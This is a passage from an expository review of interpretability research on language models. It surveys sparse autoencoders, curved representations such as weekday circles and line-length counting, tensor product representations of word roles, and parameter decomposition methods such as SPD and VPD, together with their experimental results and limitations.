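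Nested dictionaries, or Matryoshka SAEs, are a more direct response to absorption. During training, a small first group of latents has to reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. A "starts with S" latent in the first group has to activate on "short" too, because that group doesn't include the more specific latent. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which a similar ordering made dictionaries more consistent across seeds. In the artificial data, however, the Matryoshka SAE was one of the three types that recovered only 7–9% of the directions when their frequencies varied. It found somewhat more of the moderately common directions but missed some of the most common.

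Another option is to change the network to suit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe work that continues training a language model together with its SAE while keeping the dictionary's directions at right angles to each other, so that each activation has only one description. These unique descriptions apply to the adjusted model, not the original.

The other main reply is to keep using the method but accept that it doesn't produce a unique dictionary. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a pragmatically useful division of the activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Whether that is enough depends on what the dictionary is for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a single latent that classified examples in a standard language test more accurately than the test's official labels did. That latent would be just as useful if another SAE divided the activations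 differently. But some researchers wanted a complete list of features so that they could verify claims such as "this model will never lie", and for that purpose it is a serious problem if a latent appears with one training seed but not with another.

The choice of training text also matters. Sharkey and colleagues describe another case, in which SAEs trained on ordinary text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did. Someone who wants to study refusal can use the chat-trained SAEs, but they have to know in advance that they are looking for refusal.

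## What if a concept is a curve or a structured combination?

A direction suits a concept such as refusal, which is either present or absent, or sentiment, which can be stronger or weaker, because distance along the direction can represent how much of the concept there is. The days of the week aren't amounts of anything, so a single direction represents them poorly. If a network placed the days in order along one direction, starting with Monday, Sunday would be six steps from Monday even though the two are neighbours. Giving each day its own direction, at right angles to the others, would avoid this, but every pair of days would then be equally far apart, so their positions wouldn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

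Under the linear representation hypothesis, the vector for a text is the sum of the vectors for its concepts. A sum doesn't depend on order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would get the same vector. Researchers have proposed representing sentences as structured combinations of vectors, and concepts like weekdays as curves.

### Weekdays in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as needing several dimensions if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would count as separate features because they vary independently, and breeds of dog would because a dog has only one breed. A circle doesn't split in either way, since knowing one coordinate of a point narrows down the other.

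They looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, they found circles of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years, each in calendar order. They found few other shapes that they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or the search missed them.

A network may contain a circle without using it. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B solved 31 and 29 of them, and did better on months, with 125 and 143 out of 144. In these two models, Engels and colleagues learned a map from the activations at the day's token to a circle on which day number $\alpha$ sits at

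$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\; \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane's two coordinates therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that the model used. Tests in Mistral with points inside and outside the circle suggested that the angle encodes the day.

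In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds days and months as ordinary numbers and then converts the sum, rather than moving around a circle of days or months. Asked which month is six months after August, the model first adds six and eight to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method of addition for different tasks, with features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The conversion is needed because 14 and 2 are different points on a circle of 10 positions, whereas they would be the same point on a circle of 12.

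The two findings are compatible, because the intervention by Engels and colleagues shows where a model stores the day or month but not how it computes the sum.

### Counting characters along a curve

A more complete account of a curve in use comes from Anthropic. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.) In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters long, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break, although its input contains neither the character count nor the limit. It does this in four steps:

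1. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, which gives a running character count.
2. At each line break, the model records the length of the line that has just ended.
3. Other attention heads, called boundary heads, compare the current count with the earlier line length to estimate how many characters are left.
4. Near the end of the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it would write next, and predicts a line break if the word is too long.

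Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so someone who used only the probe could have wrongly concluded that the count lies along a single direction.

One advantage of a curve is that its vectors can all have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish. On a straight line with equal steps from zero, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, which causes trouble in a network that repeatedly rescales its activations.

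The other advantage concerns step 3. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, after its weights have transformed both vectors. If the count and the line length were single numbers, the head could do little more than multiply them. A count of 42 on a 50-character line would give 2,100, but so would a count of 21 on a 100-character line, where 79 characters are left instead of 8. Suppose instead that each number $n$ sits at angle $n\varphi$ on a circle, and that the head first rotates the count $i$ forward by $8\varphi$. Its comparison with line length $k$ is then

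$$\cos\big((k - i - 8)\varphi\big),$$

which is largest when eight characters are left, whatever the line length (as long as the numbers don't go all the way around the circle). The real curve is more complicated, but the boundary heads do rotate it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line length. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

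Interventions supported this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace mainly harmed predictions where the next token was a line break, and replacing the count within it changed whether the model started a new line. The researchers also noticed that some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly looked like code or delimiters.

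### What an SAE shows of a curve

The same study also describes the character count using a crosscoder (a relative of the SAE) with 10 million latents. Ten of these latents respond to the count, each over its own range, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies within their ranges. The ten latents reconstruct all 150 averages well, so Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

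The curve makes the computation easier to understand. With it, we can describe a boundary head's work as one rotation, whereas with latents we have to list the interactions between those for counts and those for line lengths. Gurnee and colleagues call this burden a "complexity tax". But they needed the latents to find the curve. They had first tried probes and patching without much success, partly because they were looking for a single direction and did not know to separate the character count from the line length. They could also draw the curve only because they knew the correct count for every token, and few concepts have known values like this.

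Crosscoders of different sizes divided this curve into similar ranges. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, another paper in the Goodfire series, found a messier picture in Llama 3.1 8B. They replace the sum of directions with a sum of points on shapes,

$$h \approx \sum_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is a point on the shape for concept $i$. An ordinary direction is the special case in which the shape is a straight ray. They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent such a shape:

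- In capture, a small fixed group of latents covers the whole shape.
- In shattering, each latent handles its own part.
- In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group is sufficient.

All three occurred in artificial data made from 48 known shapes, depending on how many latents the SAE could use at once. Capture worked best when it could use about four. Bhalla and colleagues also trained five types of SAE on Llama and counted how many latents each shape took to reconstruct. The number was well above the shape's dimension, which indicates dilution. Most of these SAEs represented calendar years with some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, and each last-digit latent became active every ten years.

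Bhalla and colleagues think this could explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different latents, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. That is plausible for years or temperatures, but it is harder to see how it would explain the missing latent for abbreviated country names in court citations.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to group latents that each capture part of the same concept. They looked for latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how common each latent is. For colours, days and temperatures, this grouped the latents better than Engels and colleagues' method of comparing their directions. It also found a new shape, related to measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

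### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If a concept lies on a curve, pushing the activations in a straight line from one value to another takes them off the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to follow the curve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Then they steered between pairs of answers, either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

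The first two columns of numbers below show how strongly distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve. The last two show how far steering moved the outputs away from that curve, so lower is better.

| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
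| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the likely answer on the way. Straight-line steering made the probability jump between non-adjacent days. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would move the outputs smoothly along the output curve. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. Steering along a fitted shape also worked better than straight-line steering for positions on a grid that the model had learned from its prompt, and the position of a car in a small video model.

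These results show that steering works better along the curve than along a straight line. But the researchers drew the curve through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it is not surprising that steering along it produces those days. The results don't show whether the parts of the curve between the days mean anything.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined this question in the same model and found little evidence that they do. When they steered around the weekday circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the outputs hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They attribute the earlier smooth results to steering so close to the output that later layers had little chance to turn a gradual change into a step. The network was least sensitive to small changes in activations within seven regions, one around each day, which extended inwards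 and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. Low sensitivity is often a sign that activations occur naturally, though they caution that it may not be reliable.

They then looked for something that might fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but explicit clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours.
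- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre along one day's spoke, and not around the circle towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text.** Activations from about 33,000 web excerpts were widely scattered, but mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

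For weekdays, then, seven separate states arranged in a circle seem a better description than a continuous ring. They keep the calendar order and leave out values that the model doesn't appear to use. The result may not hold for colours or character counts, since there are only seven days to represent. But it does show a drawback of using curves. A smooth curve can pass through any ordered set of points, so a good fit at the points is no evidence about the space between them.

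In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed interpreting a network through a different geometric unit, the polytope. A ReLU network acts as a single linear function on inputs that activate the same neurons, which divides the input space into flat-sided regions, or polytopes. The network itself determines these regions, so researchers don't have to fit a shape, but there can be an enormous number of them, and the method doesn't identify which concepts they represent.

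### Words and their roles

The problem of "dog bites man" is about how concepts fit together, and curves don't solve it. Paul Smolensky proposed a solution around 1990, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as "agent" (the one who acts) or "patient" (the one acted on). Every filler and every role has its own vector. To combine a filler $f$ with a role $r$, the method multiplies each coordinate of $f$ by each coordinate of $r$, which gives a table of numbers written $f \otimes r$. The sum of the tables for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

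Let dog be $(2, 1)$ and man $(1, 3)$, and let the agent role be $(1, 1)$ and the patient role $(1, -1)$. Dog now has a different code in each role:

$$\text{dog}\otimes\text{agent} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dog}\otimes\text{patient} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Leaving out the verb, which would need a role of its own, the two sentences become

$$\text{dog bites man} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 4 & -2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{man bites dog} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\\ 4 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

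A plain sum of the word vectors would give $(3, 4)$ for both. We can also recover who did what from the tables. Multiplying the first table by the agent vector gives $(4, 2)$, and dividing by the agent vector's squared length, 2, gives $(2, 1)$, which is dog. Multiplying by the agent vector works because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they were not, we would have to multiply by a different, specially calculated vector, but the recovery would still be exact as long as no role vector was a weighted sum of the others.

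Smolensky introduced the idea as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with Smolensky among the co-authors, asked whether ordinary networks learn something like it by themselves. Their method fits the formula

$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to a network's activations, where $W$ and $b$ allow for stretching, rotating and shifting. The researchers choose the list of fillers and roles, and training finds the vectors. They then insert the result into the network in place of its own activations. The measure of fit is the share of inputs for which the network still produces the entire correct output.

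The first experiments used four kinds of small network, including recurrent networks and transformers, that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97% for every combination of network and task. The fit was poor when all letters had the same role, because this discarded their order.

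They then applied the method to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, short programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. Here they replaced the activations for the variable part of the input at every layer. They got the best results by using roles that describe each word's place in the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and assuming that each token's activations also encode the tokens before it. With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

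The formula also predicts how to edit an activation. To make the model treat an adjective as describing the subject instead of the object, the researchers subtracted the code for the adjective in its old role and added the code for it in its new one. If the sentence says that economists stopped some polite tourists, the model should then answer as if the economists, not the tourists, were polite. Edits of this type worked 98% of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90%. To change a word's role, the researchers also had to edit the activations of other tokens. When they replaced one word with another, editing only the activation at that word worked almost as well as editing the others too.

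An ordinary dictionary of directions could reproduce all this with one direction for "dog as agent" and another for "dog as patient". But it would need a separate direction for every pairing, and knowing some of them would not help predict the rest. To test whether the networks' codes for pairings are unrelated in this way, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain pairings, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the codes were unrelated, the formula could only guess which filler goes where, and it would get an input with three new pairings right at most one time in six. It did clearly better than this in nearly all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This is the strongest evidence that the networks combine words and roles systematically.

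The method's main drawback is that someone has to propose the roles, and a richer set of roles can also fit a network that uses a simpler one. For example, positions counted from both ends will fit a network that only counts from the left, so a good fit doesn't show which roles the network uses. But a larger set of roles doesn't always fit better. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours fitted worse than positions counted from both ends, even though there were 729 possible roles instead of 21.

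The measure of fit also counts correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the formula reproduces the network's mistakes. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the final full stop. It got 71% of sentences exactly right from the real activations and 96% from the formula's fitted activations. They take this to mean that the model has the structure only approximately and that the formula cleans it up. If so, the formula describes a tidier system than the network itself and leaves out whatever else the real activations contain.

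## Should the parts be found in the weights?

Neurons, directions and curves describe a network's activations, which depend on the input as well as the network. This is why the choice of text affected whether an SAE had a good latent for refusal. The weights are the same whatever the text, and they determine what the network does with it. Goodfire compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading the thoughts doesn't immediately explain the computation behind them.

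Transcoders try to describe a layer's computation, but they replace the layer with something built differently. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that when a layer only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, a transcoder can describe it with ever more latents, each for a narrower range of inputs, even though the layer does the same thing to every input. They belong to a group, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, that divides the network's weights into parts instead.

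### A network as a single vector

The first of their methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), comes from Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector. Training changes this vector step by step, so they think it natural to look for the network's mechanisms in the same space. A parameter component is a vector of the same length, and the components sum to the network's weights. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue may be spread over many neurons in several layers and still be a single component. Removing that component would change the output only on texts that require this knowledge.

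The small brightness network from the beginning shows how this works. Four weights copy the left and right brightness to the hidden units, and two more compute the output $3h_1 + h_2$. As a vector, the network is

$$(1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1).$$

The first component processes the left half of the picture and the second processes the right half. If the right half is black, removing all or any fraction of the second component does not change the output.

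Components for contrast and total brightness would also sum to these weights. But a picture with one black half has both contrast and brightness, so the network would need both components. If most pictures have one black half, "left" and "right" give the shorter description. The same is true of the rotated network, where the left and right components each involve both hidden units. If the two halves were always equally bright, the network would never need the contrast component, and dividing it into contrast and brightness would give the shorter description. So this approach can favor one description over the other, but which one it favors depends on which pictures are common.

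Braun and colleagues want a decomposition to meet three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** the components sum to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves few layers and few directions within them.

Each requirement rules out an unhelpful answer that the other two would allow. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as one component. Without minimality, each weight could count as a separate component. Without faithfulness, the components could imitate the network's behaviour by some other means. The aim is a short description of what the network uses on each input.

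APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. It keeps only the most important components, runs the network with their sum as its weights, and adjusts the components to reproduce the original output. Two further penalties enforce faithfulness and simplicity. On three toy models, Braun and colleagues recovered the mechanisms they expected, with small errors. But every component takes as much memory as the whole network, so a thousand components for a model with a billion weights would require storing a trillion numbers. APD also worked only within a narrow range of settings. In particular, the researcher has to choose how many components to keep, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a real model.

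### Testing components with random masks

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) makes the components much smaller. It splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each rank-one component reads its input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes its output along another, $u_c$. A rank-one component of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to specify, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues call these pieces subcomponents, because a complete mechanism may consist of several. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

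SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a direct test. For each input, training goes through these steps:

1. Run the original network and record its output.
2. Use a second, learned function to predict the causal importance $g$ of each component. A value of 1 means that the network needs the component on this input, and 0 means that it doesn't.
3. For each component, draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and multiply the component by the mask $m = g + (1 - g)\,r$.
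4. Run the network with the masked components and compare its output with the original.
5. Adjust the components and the predicted importances to bring the two outputs closer, while keeping the sum of the components close to the original weights and every $g$ as low as possible.

If $g = 0.2$, for instance, the mask is a random number between 0.2 and 1. With $r = 0.5$ it is 0.6, so the component has 60% of its normal strength, and the network's output must not change. If it does, training raises $g$, which narrows the range of the mask. At $g = 1$ the component always keeps its full strength. The penalty on $g$ pushes $g$ down, so a component ends up with high importance only if the output depends on it.

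Masking components partially and independently is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant ones at once. Suppose one component adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant. With masks of 0.9 and 0.3, they add 1.2 to the output instead of 0, which shows that the network depends on them.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy models whose mechanisms they mostly knew. In the toy model of superposition with five features and two dimensions, SPD could use up to 20 components and used five, one for each feature. The components had the right directions and were within about 1% of the right length, whereas APD had made them about 10% too short. The researchers then inserted a layer that passes its two-dimensional input on unchanged. SPD described this layer with two components, although five features pass through it. APD failed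 on this model. SPD also found the expected components in networks that spread their computations over two or three layers.

Another toy network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. In the matrix leading into the neurons, SPD found one component per function. APD had divided the matrix leading out of them into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 that were active together and so effectively formed one large component. The researchers had not known beforehand which answer to expect. They now think SPD is right and attribute APD's error to a badly chosen setting. That is plausible, but they relied partly on the method they were testing to decide which answer was correct. SPD also split this matrix into roughly one part per function when the penalty on $g$ was too high.

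### Decomposing a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed a small but complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They trained the model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on ordinary text. They left out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, and decomposed the remaining 28 million parameters, which are in 24 matrices.

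Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) uses SPD's random masks and also searches for the worst ones. Random masks can miss serious faults because errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant components each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Random masks between 0 and 1 typically change the total by about 0.3. A search that keeps the upward shifts and removes the downward ones changes it by 5.

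VPD also adds a penalty for components that are often important. Some earlier components had done two unrelated jobs, one when the input was strongly positive along the direction they read and the other when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. The new penalty for a component that is fully important $s$ times in a batch of text is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. Ignoring the constant factor, the penalty is 25.4 for one component that is fully important eight times, but 18.6 in total for two that are fully important four times each, so it favors splitting the two jobs between components.

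VPD started with 38,912 components, and about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text under different masks. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model took to reach the same loss.

| Components in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
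| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones randomly masked | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last two rows show that the components VPD marks as unimportant still affect the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues note that 8–27% compares well with the 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, which replaced activations at only one layer. But the comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size and training.

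Many components had recognisable roles. In an attention module, each head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens. One query component and one key component, both in use at nearly every token, made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across these heads, while removing any other query component had no visible effect. Another query component, for verbs such as "is" and "seems", worked with a key component for "it" to detect phrases like "it is". These mechanisms spanned more than one head, so studying heads separately would have revealed only parts of them.

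### A circuit that looks too small

The search for the worst masks also matters when researchers explain a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of components that predicts "her" when they remove all the others. They found six, in two pathways. One carries the gender of "princess" to the next token, and the other makes an object pronoun more likely after the verb "lost". With only these six components, the probability rose to 0.895.

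The six components are a doubtful explanation because they outperform the whole model. When the researchers searched for the masks on the other components that most harmed the prediction, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six push the model towards "her" but don't suppress the pathways that would predict something else. When the researchers searched again for a set that could withstand such masks, they kept 150 components, and the probability under the worst masks was 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are too small for the same reason.

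Some of those 150 may matter only in contrived situations, however. A network in superposition contains many inactive circuits that each contribute a little noise, and a search for the worst masks can make that noise add up, as in the example with 100 components. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the whole decomposition, they make the search use the same masks across a batch of texts so that it has to find systematic faults, but a search on a single prompt has no such restriction. They have no firm answer to how much robustness to demand, and suggest considering which combinations of components someone might realistically want to remove.

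By a strict standard, the decomposition is not robust. The KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Identical predictions would give 0, and a model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than the transcoders did, partly because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better. One set of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

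But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Transcoders trained only on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received one another's imperfect outputs instead. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. This favours VPD as an account of the original network, because a good copy of a layer should work whichever other layers are replaced.

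VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use each time. With transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. To see why VPD differs, suppose every training text had its own component, which reproduced the right output for that text. This decomposition would pass a test that used only the important component for each text, but it would fail VPD's test because the masks also switch on components for other texts, which spoil the output.

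To test how coherent each component was, the researchers asked a language model to pick out the one example that did not activate the component. VPD components did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a component that was active at the start of emoticons and changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, with some side effects on other text. A conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples did better, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case. In a hackathon project on the same decomposition, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuning worked better when restricted to the one component whose label mentioned only German. Both results suggest that the labels are informative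 about what the components do, although each concerns a favourable example.

### Connections that do no useful work

Even with well-chosen parts, it can be hard to see from the weights how the parts affect each other. If one part writes to the residual stream along $u$ and a later part reads along $v$, the strength of their direct connection is $u \cdot v$, called a virtual weight. When many parts share a narrow stream, few of these products are zero. In the pentagon of five features, each feature only needs a connection to its own output, but it also has a connection of 0.31 to each neighbour.

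In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such interference in a real but very small model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and used a transcoder to divide its MLP into features. Then they wrote out the about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs.

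The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is a side effect of fitting 4,096 tokens into a stream of 256 dimensions, and other pathways outweigh it. Someone reading the weights would think that the model had learned a strange spelling rule.

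To find such weights, Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight is effective if removing it would noticeably change the model's predictions, and helpful if removing it would make them worse. Large weights were often neither. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second. But effectiveness did not separate all the helpful weights from the harmful ones, and measuring helpfulness directly takes a lot of computation even in a model this small.

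Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Performance suffered badly when they kept only 1%, which is about as many weights as the original model has. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were helpful on average, but an estimated 2.4% accounted for 90% of the benefit. That is still about 8 million weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

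Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering won't be enough and that the model needs to be divided into better parts, since the same network can have many connections in one basis and few in another. Their parts were tokens and transcoder features, so the result doesn't show that VPD components would be equally hard to read, but they expect similar interference between parameter components. Bushnaq and colleagues say that tracing influence between components on one prompt does not yet explain how the components jointly compute the answer.

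### Cost, settings and data

VPD takes a lot of compute even for a small model. The network that predicts the importances has eight layers and, going by its published dimensions, roughly 540 million parameters, about 19 times the number of weights it helps to decompose. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the compute needed by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. This could suit someone studying one behaviour, but it doesn't provide a complete list of parts.

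According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the method also still usually needs extensive tuning for each new model, particularly of the penalty on importance and two learning rates. Too high a penalty destroys the decomposition, and too low a one leaves too many components active. The LessWrong post that announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about.

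Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) found otherwise in *Weights Read and Write Features* when they applied VPD to one weight matrix in Google's Gemma 2 2B. A language model had to pick the odd one out of five examples. It scored 0.20 on VPD's components, no better than chance, and 0.62 on components from their own method. That method learns an SAE and a set of weight components together, and each component is active only when its SAE latent is. It also learns from the matrix's output, whereas VPD learns from the network's final output, many layers later. Training VPD on the matrix's output as well narrowed the gap but did not close it.

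The low score may partly reflect VPD's sensitivity to settings, since its inventors did not do the tuning. The rival method also drops two of VPD's safeguards, the requirements that the components sum to the original weights and that the inactive ones be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that these had mixed or negative effects. Its components may therefore be less faithful to the weights, even if they are easier to label.

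Parts found in the weights also depend on data, because a component's causal importance is always its importance on some input. In the brightness network, different pictures led to different components. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that VPD seems to rely on each component mattering for only a few tokens. The post's authors replied that VPD found the pair of components for attending to recent tokens, even though that pair is in use almost everywhere. They agreed that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer that are all in use at every token, or circuits that are always in use together.

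### Does the shortest account find real parts?

If the network had one true set of mechanisms, VPD should find much the same components when trained again with a different random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component with its closest counterpart from another seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that components read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower, at 0.44 and 0.35, but ordinary transcoders scored much higher, at 0.81 and 0.61. So the number of components VPD uses is stable across seeds, but the components themselves differ.

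They reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that being faithful to the network's computation matters more than agreement between seeds. This is a reasonable defence of VPD as a tool, but weakens the original hope of finding the network's own mechanisms. They also say they have no principled measure of how simple a component is. The number of directions it uses and how often the network's computation depends on it are only stand-ins, and a different stand-in could lead to different parts.

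## Can theory say which variables a system must contain?

Researchers use parameter decomposition, like the methods that divide activations, to look for the parts of a network that has already been trained. Two theories start instead from the problem the network has to solve. Computational mechanics specifies what any system must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible. The theory of natural latents concerns which hidden quantities two observers of the same world must both be able to express, even if they model it differently. If these theories apply to neural networks, researchers could know what to look for before they examine one.

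### Grouping pasts by their futures

The central idea of computational mechanics is the causal state, which *Tools for network dynamics* credits to work by Crutchfield and collaborators, beginning with Crutchfield and Young in 1989. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_1) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_2).$$

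Suppose a source endlessly repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who has watched long enough knows the current position in this pattern, and nothing else about the past, including the earlier random digits, helps with prediction. There are then three causal states, one for each position.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states, which group pasts that give the same distribution over futures, are the unique smallest representation that allows the most accurate prediction possible. This determines which pasts the smallest optimal predictor should treat as the same, but not how a network should encode these groups in its activations.

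### Beliefs about hidden states

The usual model of a source of symbols is a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who has seen only a few symbols may not know which state the source is in, and can then at best give each state a probability. Computational mechanics calls this list of probabilities a belief.

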